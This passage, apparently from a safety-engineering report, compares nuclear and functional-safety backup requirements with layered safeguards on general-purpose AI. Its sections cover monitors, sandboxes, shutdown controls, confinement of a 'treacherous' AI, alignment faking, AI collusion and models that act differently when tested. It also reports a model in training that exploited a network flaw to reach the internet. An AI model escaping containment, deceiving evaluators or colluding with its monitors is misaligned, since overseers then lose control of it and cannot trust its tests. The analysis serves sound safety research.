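In September 2023, American nuclear regulations did not explicitly address AI, according to *Status Report on Regulatory Criteria Applicable to the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Muhlheim, Ramuhalli and colleagues, 2023). At that time, plants used AI only for tasks that were not safety-related. But AI needs a digital platform, so it would have to meet existing requirements for instrumentation and control. The NRC's rules on common-cause software failure would therefore be a natural starting point for an AI system that could affect safety.

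The 2021 report for Britain's regulator supports using safety monitors to reduce how much assurance the AI itself needs. It describes them as particularly useful where the plant can move to a safe state, or at least to a state of minimal risk. To design a monitor, engineers need to analyse the hazards of both the AI and the monitored system, and justify the signals the monitor uses. The report does not list the accidents that the backup must handle.

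It does suggest that AI should get more scrutiny the more important its task is and the more independently of human operators it works. An illustrative scale has four levels of "assurance challenge", from an AI system that only advises operators on a task of low safety importance to one that acts without supervision on a highly important task. The scale could guide how much evidence an inspector wants, but it doesn't give a failure probability for each level.

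The Canadian, UK and US nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC) are most concerned about AI whose failure could significantly affect safety and whose output people may not have time to check, such as an algorithm that controls or protects a reactor. Such AI must either work properly or have more robust equipment to deal with its failures. Where the AI's performance is uncertain, the regulators advise considering whether the consequences are tolerable or whether "another independent system of sufficient reliability" can manage them.

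The phrase comes close to requiring a backup, but it does not quantify "sufficient". The regulators also state that the paper is neither a requirement nor guidance, and the NRC presents the collaboration as a way to harmonize regulatory thinking. A nuclear operator would still need to justify its backup under national rules.

European law covers a wider range of machines. Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those arising from interaction with people or other systems. Developers may achieve robustness through "technical redundancy solutions, which may include backup or fail-safe plans", but the article does not require every high-risk system to have a backup. It also does not specify which accidents a backup must cover, require the backup to be independent, or limit how much a developer may rely on the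 AI.

One of the Act's recitals, which explain its aims, mentions mechanisms that safely interrupt an AI system when it detects certain anomalies or leaves predetermined boundaries. A Simplex monitor would fit that description. The Act leaves the detail to technical standards. *A requirements model for AI algorithms in functional safety-critical systems* (Klüver, Greisbach and colleagues, 2024) still reported a gap between international AI standards and the harmonized European standards that the Act needs.

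Functional safety standards, which govern equipment that must act correctly to prevent harm, are more specific about backups. Klüver and colleagues describe a machine with a main channel that performs the safety function and a second channel that tests the first and can switch the machine to a safe state. The second channel should be as independent as possible, so that it can reach the safe state whatever the condition of the main channel. Its scope therefore includes every failure of the main channel but not every sensor fault, because a faulty input can make the main channel respond wrongly before the test equipment detects the fault.

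A better arrangement has two diverse channels, each able to perform the safety function on its own. Klüver and colleagues note that traditional functional safety requirements do not permit AI-based algorithms in safety circuits, but they see a possible use for AI as a diverse addition to a conventional channel, which would remain in place.

A newer document, ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024, deals specifically with AI and functional safety. As a technical report, it provides information but does not set requirements.

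| Source | Accidents the backup must cover | Independence from the AI | Limit on credit for the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ONR report, 2021 | No list, but designers need a hazard analysis | Evidence needed where a claim depends on it | No numerical limit |
| CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC paper, 2024 | No list | Advised where the AI's performance is uncertain | No numerical limit, and no method for calculating its failure probability |
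| EU AI Act, Article 15(4) | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| Machine safety standards, as Klüver and colleagues describe them | All conditions in the main channel | As much as possible | Traditional requirements keep AI out of the safety circuit |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024 | Sets no requirement | Sets no requirement | Sets no requirement |

The older standards are stricter largely because they apply to equipment with a defined safety function and a known safe state. An equally precise rule would be hard to write for every high-risk AI system, since the Act also covers software used in hiring and education. But a regulator of nuclear plants or machinery could require the owner to list the failures the AI can cause, show how the backup handles each one when the AI gives the worst possible commands, and justify any event left out.

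### Can the safety case ignore how often the AI fails?

The main attraction of a conventional backup is that the owner doesn't have to prove the AI is highly reliable. If the backup can recover from anything the AI does, the plant can benefit from better control without the owner claiming any credit for the AI in the safety case. The owner can also test and analyse the backup with established methods. This is a good argument, particularly when the backup is simple and engineers already understand it.

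But the owner still needs to know how often the backup will have to act. Suppose a backup fails once in 1,000 demands. If a conventional controller needs it once in ten years, an accident happens once in 10,000 years. If an AI controller needs it ten times a year, an accident happens once a century. To match the conventional controller's accident rate, the backup could fail no more than once in 100,000 demands, which is the limit of what British inspectors generally accept.

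So a safety case that uses a low demand rate gives the AI some credit. The owner can reduce this dependence by assuming a high rate, counting how often the backup acts, and withdrawing the AI if the backup acts more often than assumed. This is easier than proving that an AI will almost never fail, because frequent events quickly provide data. The count may no longer be valid after the owner retrains the AI or changes its task. The three regulators also warn that evidence about an AI's performance can soon become obsolete if the AI keeps learning in service.

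Very frequent demands also change how engineers should measure the backup's reliability. The hypothetical shutdown system develops a disabling fault once in 50 years. Monthly tests help if the plant rarely needs the system, because a test will probably find the fault before the next demand. If the AI needs it every day, the next demand will probably come before the next test, and the plant will have an accident about once in 50 years. IEC 61508, the basic functional safety standard, therefore rates systems by failures per hour when demands come more than once a year.

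### People as the backup

An operator may be able to handle problems that a simple controller can't. But the three regulators warn that people who see an AI system work well for a long time may stop checking it, and then they are no longer an effective backup. Others may distrust the AI and override it when it is right. Alarms, training and conventional software can reduce these problems, but the operator still has to notice the failure, understand the state of the plant and take control.

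*Automation criterion for Small Modular Reactors* (Mascherona, Puisa and colleagues, 2025) argues that the handover from automatic to manual control is itself a major hazard. In a 2010 incident at Arkansas Nuclear One, an American plant, the transfer of rod control from automatic to manual was not properly completed, and power rose rapidly within about 40 seconds. The control system was conventional, but an AI system could fail in the same way. Under Canada's normal 15-minute rule, an analyst would not credit the operator with stopping a rise that fast.

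Mascherona and colleagues used System Theoretic Process Analysis to look for other unsafe handovers. The AI may request help too late or fail to recognize that it needs help. The operator may take over without understanding the situation, or return control while the fault remains. The operator may also take control from a working AI during a task that only the AI can perform safely. Mascherona and colleagues propose accepting high levels of automation only if the risk of these transfers is acceptable. This seems a sensible addition to testing the AI and the backup separately.

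### When stopping is not safe

The rover could stop in the corridor and wait. Klüver and colleagues point out that stopping may not be safe for an aircraft in flight, a moving car or a heart pacemaker. A reactor is in between, because it can shut down its chain reaction but still needs cooling afterwards. When stopping is not enough, the backup has to keep performing at least part of the task.

The pendulum shows that this is possible. It had no safe stopped state because its task was to keep the rod upright, but the backup could balance the rod with a simple formula. Many AI systems have harder tasks. If a car uses AI to recognize pedestrians because conventional software can't do it well enough, a conventional backup can't recognize them reliably either. The backup might use radar to brake for any large object, or slow down and pull over when the cameras become unreliable. Each of these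 measures would help in some accidents, but the car would still depend on the AI in the others.

The CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC accept that in some applications conventional technology may be unable to prevent the consequences of an AI failure, and that these may be severe enough to make AI very hard to justify. They are more open to AI where failure is tolerable and the benefit is clear, such as handling hazardous material in a sealed glove box to reduce workers' radiation exposure. In such cases, the designer might need only a way to recover from a mistake, rather than a second system that can do the whole job.

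## What would it take to credit layers of safeguards on general-purpose AI?

The pendulum had one task, so its designers could define failure exactly. A general-purpose AI model can answer questions, write programs and operate other software, and can do harm through any of these. No simple controller can take over all its work, so developers put several safeguards around the model and expect one to catch what another misses, an approach engineers call defence in depth.

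To credit layers of AI safeguards as a nuclear regulator would, someone has to establish which failures each layer covers and how often the layers fail together. Developers know roughly what each safeguard is for, but researchers have only begun to measure how often safeguards fail together.

### What the layers do, and how fast

Developers first train a model by rewarding it for behaving as they intend, which includes refusing dangerous requests. Filters check what the user sends and what the model produces. Monitors check the model's actions, and its written reasoning where they can see it, for signs of trouble. Access limits restrict the files, tools and networks the model can reach. During training and testing, developers usually keep the model in a sandbox, a computing environment with few outside connections. If all this fails, staff or an automatic control can stop the model.

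Developers don't rely on every layer equally at all times. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company depends more on sandboxes and monitoring during training, when it is less certain of the model's alignment (how reliably the model does what its developers intend). Alignment and system-level controls matter more once the model has wider access. A developer can therefore list the same layers at every stage even though only some of them provide most of the protection.

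Speed also limits what a layer can do. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. For likely violations of critical security boundaries, staff should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Once they give the order, a control can cut off further output from research workloads within 35 seconds, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese press report. Like a reactor's control rods, the control acts quickly once triggered, but the order to trigger it may come up to an hour after the concern surfaces.

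A developer who wanted credit for monitoring and shutdown would have to show that the model could not do unacceptable harm in that hour. For harm that could happen faster, the safety case would have to rely on the sandbox or alignment. Stopping the model's output also would not stop programs it had already started on other people's computers.

OpenAI built the stop control into the infrastructure that runs its models, so research teams don't each have to build their own. This makes the control independent of mistakes in any one team's software, but a fault in the shared infrastructure could disable it for every team.

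### Three safeguards that amount to one

In this invented example, a developer expects 1,000 incidents a year and has three safeguards. Each safeguard stops nine out of ten incidents of the kinds it can act on. When two of them can act on the same incident, they fail independently.

Most incidents are accidental misuse, such as a user asking in good faith about mixing two cleaning products that together give off a poisonous gas. In deliberate misuse, the user wants to cause harm and the model mistakes the request for a legitimate one. In the remaining incidents, the model exceeds its authority, for example by deleting a colleague's files when a user asks it to tidy a shared folder.

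| Kind of incident (invented) | Number | Refusal training | Content filter | Permission limits | Incidents that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental misuse | 900 | Acts | Acts | Do not act | 9 |
| Deliberate misuse | 80 | Does not act | Acts | Do not act | 8 |
| Model exceeds its authority | 20 | Does not act | Does not act | Act | 2 |
| All | 1,000 | | | | 19 |

Of every 1,000 incidents, 19 get through. If the developer counts three layers and multiplies their failure rates, it will expect only one. The estimate is too low because two of the three kinds of incident have only one working safeguard, and one in ten of those incidents gets through.

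The total can also mislead a developer about which safeguard most needs a backup. Permission limits are the only safeguard that stops a model from exceeding its authority, and the 20 incidents of that kind might include the most harmful ones. But permission limits look the least important by the total, because only 37 incidents would get through without them, compared with 100 without refusal training and 172 without the filter.

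Suppose the developer adds a second filter that catches nine out of ten of whatever the first misses. The total falls from 19 to 3.7, but the filter doesn't reduce the number of incidents in which the model exceeds its authority. There are still two, now more than half of the total. The AP1000 backup had a similar effect, because it removed most of the risk from common events and left the pipe breaks as the largest remaining risk.

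A nuclear analyst would take each row separately, assume that its best safeguard has failed, and calculate what protection remains. Only the row for accidental misuse would pass that test.

### Confinement modelled on a nuclear plant

Turchin (2021), in *Catching Treacherous Turn*, borrowed directly from reactors. He collected more than 50 ideas for confining a dangerous AI and arranged them in four levels, like the defences of a nuclear plant:

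- The design should make failure harmless, so that the AI halts or reports an error, much as a reactor's physics can limit its chain reaction.
- Circuit breakers should stop the AI if it turns against its owners or starts to improve itself without permission. Turchin compares them with emergency rods that respond to a rise in neutrons.
- Isolation from the outside world should contain whatever the circuit breakers miss.
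- Remote measures should try to stop an AI that has escaped.

Turchin calculates that if each of four independent layers fails one time in ten, all four fail together one time in 10,000. He also notes the main objection, that a capable enough agent may get through every layer.

To illustrate the objection, suppose an AI has a 90 per cent chance of being weak, in which case each layer fails to hold it 1 per cent of the time, and a 10 per cent chance of being strong, in which case each layer fails 91 per cent of the time. Each layer still fails 10 per cent of the time on average. But a strong AI gets past all four layers about 69 per cent of the time, so the overall chance of escape is nearly 7 per cent, almost 700 times Turchin's figure. Eckhardt and Lee found the same effect with hard demands, but here the AI's capability makes the layers fail together.

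Turchin thinks confinement might hold an AI of roughly human ability for a while, and should be used to prevent anything stronger from developing. He does not claim it would hold a superintelligent AI. Since he expects confinement to fail eventually, he recommends using the most powerful systems only a limited number of times. If each use carries a one in 10,000 chance of catastrophe, the chance of avoiding one is about 90 per cent over 1,000 uses and 37 per cent over 10,000. A limit on uses may suit an AI that answers a few important scientific questions, but a popular chatbot handles far more than 10,000 requests every day.

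Stopping a model can do harm if hospitals, banks or power companies depend on it. Regulators could require providers to keep a safe fallback for such services, much as hospitals must have backup power. If a model became dangerous, its provider would switch customers to a weaker model it trusted more, or to software without AI. A shutdown would then do less harm, so the provider might order one earlier.

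A regulator would have to set the scope of this fallback for each service. An online tutor can probably go without a model for a day, while a system that controls machinery may need a replacement within seconds, which means keeping computers ready. An older model may also have the weakness that forced the switch. If the same kind of misuse works on both models, switching doesn't remove the danger. The fallback helps only while the provider controls the computers running the dangerous model.

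### Which conditions defeat several techniques?

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) examines whether AI alignment methods tend to fail under the same conditions. If ten techniques each failed one time in ten but always failed together, the combination would still fail one time in ten, and a single technique that failed one time in 100 would be ten times safer.

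They compared seven techniques. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and the model is trained to give more of the kind they prefer. In another version, a second model rates the answers according to written principles. Weak-to-strong generalization uses a weaker supervisor to train a more capable model, in the hope that the model will outperform its supervisor. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge.

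Iterated amplification has a person divide a hard task among weaker AI systems and then trains a stronger system on their combined work. Representation engineering finds patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and changes those patterns. Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals of its own.

For each technique, Dung and Mai considered seven conditions that might make it fail. The table groups their judgements by condition.

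| Condition | Techniques that may fail | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Developers are unwilling or unable to pay the cost of safety | Scientist AI, iterated amplification | Debate |
| AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Models start pretending to be aligned early in development | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | Iterated amplification |
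| AI systems collude with each other | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI, iterated amplification |
| Training on a narrow task causes misbehaviour in many others | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | None |
| Judging a task is not much easier than doing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | None |
| Models generalize from alignment training in dangerous ways | All except Scientist AI | None |

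Iterated amplification is unclear in two rows because Dung and Mai describe it as vulnerable to deception and collusion in their discussion but list it as vulnerable to neither in their summary table. They also describe Scientist AI as vulnerable to extreme capability in the discussion but mark that vulnerability as uncertain in the table.

People cannot reliably reward true answers on subjects they don't understand, so human feedback may fail when a model knows much more than its raters. A model that pretends to be aligned during training may earn good ratings and behave differently afterwards. With AI feedback, the rating model might collude with the model it rates. The fifth condition in the table comes from experiments in which models trained to write insecure code then misbehaved in unrelated areas.

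The three cheapest techniques, human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training, do worst as a group. Five of the seven conditions may defeat all three. Of the other two conditions, collusion threatens two of the techniques and cost threatens none. Dung and Mai conclude that relying only on these methods carries high risk. They want more research on techniques that fail in different conditions, even if they fail more often. Scientist AI has few weaknesses in their analysis but would probably be less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future. Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects might accept lower capability where private companies would not.

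Cost differs from the other items on the list because it keeps developers from using a technique but doesn't make the technique fail once they use it. Adding another layer can't compensate for cost, because a developer who combines two techniques has to pay for both. Monitoring also adds to the bill, and Help Net Security puts the cost of OpenAI's at an estimated 20 per cent on top of the computing being monitored.

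Dung and Mai's most practical suggestion is to combine debate with representation engineering, because one is strong where the other is weak. Besides cost, the table lists six conditions. In five of them, only one of the two methods might work: debate under early deception, and representation engineering under extreme capability, collusion, narrow training and tasks that are hard to judge. The sixth, dangerous generalization, threatens both, so neither is expected to work.

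Using both techniques is better than using either alone, but they cover different conditions, so neither backs up the other. If a regulator credited only the less effective technique in each condition, as Canada did for shutdown systems by using the word "each", it might give the pair no credit.

Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it rests more on argument than on measurement. They define a technique as vulnerable if it has a non-negligible chance of failing under a given condition. A vulnerable technique may still work quite often, so their table can't provide the probabilities that a safety case would need. Suppose early deception makes each of three techniques fail half the time, independently of the others. All three then fail together one time in eight, so even layers that share a weakness can reduce the risk considerably.

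Dung and Mai also left out monitoring, access limits and safety tests, the layers most likely to catch a model whose alignment training has failed, though they regard these as promising parts of a fuller defence. Whether a monitor adds an independent layer depends partly on what it is built from.

### Do models miss each other's mistakes?

Many monitors are themselves AI models, and some come from the same developer as the model they check. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) raises the concern that models may have the same blind spots because they share training data, training methods or a common ancestor.

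Two entirely separate companies may still have bought or trained very similar models. Ghanem points out that choosing a different vendor does little about shared public training data.

Some evidence supports this. Ghanem cites an analysis of about 331,000 C programs written by nine leading models. At least 62 per cent of the programs had security flaws, and the models differed only slightly and made broadly the same errors. He also reports that Goel and colleagues found that more capable models agree on wrong answers more often, after allowing for chance. Two preprints from 2026 repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI coding agents in place of students, and both found substantial common-mode failure.

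Ghanem proposes a test of whether a model and its checker are independent. The tester divides the rate at which the checker misses the model's own flaws by the rate at which it misses flaws that someone planted independently. A ratio of 1 indicates independence, and a higher ratio means the checker is unusually bad at catching this model's mistakes.

Suppose a coding model makes a dangerous mistake in 1,000 of every million tasks. Its monitor misses 2 per cent of planted mistakes, so the developer expects 20 to escape. But the monitor misses 20 per cent of the model's own mistakes, and 200 escape. The ratio is 10. (These figures are invented.)

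The monitor is still worth having even though the layers are correlated, because it stops 800 mistakes out of 1,000. But the developer claimed that it reduces risk fiftyfold, when the true figure is fivefold.

A high ratio doesn't prove that the two models share a blind spot, because planted mistakes may be easier to spot than natural ones, whoever made them. A developer could check this by also testing the monitor on natural mistakes made by people or by unrelated models.

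Checks that don't rely on a trained model can restore independence for the faults they cover. A permission rule that blocks deletion in certain folders works the same way whichever model sends the command. But the rule won't protect a folder that its author forgot to include. Human reviewers can lose their independence if they read the machine's assessment before making their own.

Ghanem separates these findings from his larger hypothesis that models from one source will fail together when they build, defend and test the same software. Nobody has yet measured such shared failures across all three roles.

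### What developers and lawmakers ask for

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how its practices align with the code and with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. The framework covers "catastrophic" risks as defined in the California law and "systemic" risks as defined in the AI Act. It applies to models OpenAI has released and, for risks from models getting around oversight, to some it uses only internally.

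Canada's 1977 policy also defined its scope by the harm that could result, but it added tasks that each shutdown system had to perform alone. A policy that names only a category of harm does not specify which safeguard has to work when another has failed.

Developers also write their own safety policies, which METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes as protocols for keeping the risks of the most advanced models at an acceptable level. METR, which evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. OpenAI's policy is its Preparedness Framework. The company was preparing a new edition in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). A developer can keep total risk at an acceptable level with one very good safeguard or several mediocre ones, just as a reactor operator can meet the American limits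 on core damage either way.

The closest approach to nuclear practice is the safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI published early guidelines for using such arguments before it starts or continues a major round of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for its results. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

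OpenAI's training safety guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that they don't apply to deployment. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by 卜, describes several checks on the safety case. Someone outside the team that wrote it writes a dissenting report, and each senior reviewer can veto the training run. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. If a new problem could invalidate the safety case, OpenAI pauses every run that depends on it.

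These measures partly provide the three things a nuclear regulator would look for. On scope, the monitoring has to catch known types of misaligned behaviour. These serve as a rough list of what it must cover, but the list can't include a failure that nobody has seen.

OpenAI does test containment as if alignment, the primary safeguard, had already failed, by having its strongest models try to reach the internet or escape their sandbox. An equivalent test of monitoring would assume that the sandbox had failed too, and measure whether the monitors raised the alarm soon enough for someone to act.

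Neither press account mentions a cap on the credit a developer may claim for the layers together. In its November post, OpenAI says it evaluates whether the "combined protections are sufficient" for a model's capabilities and access. That sounds like joint credit, which is understandable because no developer has a single safeguard that is sufficient on its own. But losing one layer may then be enough to exceed the limit, as in the invented accident D.

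OpenAI has already had one layer of safeguards fail. On 20 September, a model in training used a flaw in the network configuration to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, IT之家 reports. It evidently did not think the remaining layers justified continuing. Canadian reactors likewise may not run at power when a shutdown system is known to be unavailable.

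Lawmakers have also considered emergency powers to shut down AI systems. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a November 2026 commentary, discusses three proposals from California and Congress, none of them yet law. It sensibly objects that a shutdown power needs a defined trigger, someone with the authority to act and a tested procedure. A reactor trip has all three, including a set value for each parameter that can trigger it.

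Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The body could start by agreeing on a list of failures that every developer's safeguards must handle.

### Where the nuclear comparison weakens

Such a list would be much less stable than a reactor's. Nuclear engineers can study a plant's pipes, pumps and valves and work out most of the ways it might lose coolant. AI developers often learn through use what a new model can do wrong. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, from July 2026, OpenAI reported that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks had revealed failures that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and added monitoring before restoring limited use.

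A list can still be useful if it has a catch-all entry, as Canada's list for shutdown systems did. An AI developer could add an entry for any action outside the model's authority that could cause serious harm, whatever its cause. Such an entry helps more with containment and permission limits, which don't depend much on why the model acts, than with training and filters, which have to recognize particular kinds of behaviour.

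People who misuse AI also learn from failure. The case for a partial-scope nuclear backup depends on rare accidents staying rare, and pipe breaks don't become more likely when someone notices that the backup doesn't cover them. An attacker who discovers a gap will return to it and tell others, so the share of incidents that fall in the gap may rise quickly. In the invented example, the filter misses one in ten attempts at deliberate misuse. Someone who makes ten independent attempts has a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, so a safety case should count determined attackers as well as attempts.

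A different problem is that a model may behave better when it recognizes that it is being tested, which a shutdown rod cannot do. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI's guidelines call for tracking whether models recognize tests and for thresholds at which such recognition would block a training run.

Tests can provide much weaker evidence if the model recognizes them. Suppose a model passes the 4,600 tests needed to support a claim of one failure in 1,000 demands. If it recognizes nine out of ten tests and behaves well in those regardless of how it would behave if it didn't recognize them, only the other 460 count. Those support a claim of about one failure in 100 demands, and only if they resemble real use.

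Westover (2026) argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that problems like these go beyond missing data, because nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Reviewers would have to rely on unprincipled judgement while under pressure to let development continue, and companies might end up with approval to carry on dangerously. He also objects that a safety case for deployment does nothing about other dangers, such as the theft of a company's research.

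His argument is persuasive against a claim that a whole model is safe, but weaker against a narrow claim about one safeguard and one kind of failure, such as the claim that a permission limit stops a model from deleting files outside a given folder. Engineers can test that claim with the worst commands they can devise, without trusting the model. The process industry similarly credits protection layers one scenario at a time, often for no more than a tenfold reduction in risk. A developer who followed that practice could claim some risk reduction for permission limits now, but would have to claim very little for alignment training until someone finds a way to measure its effect.
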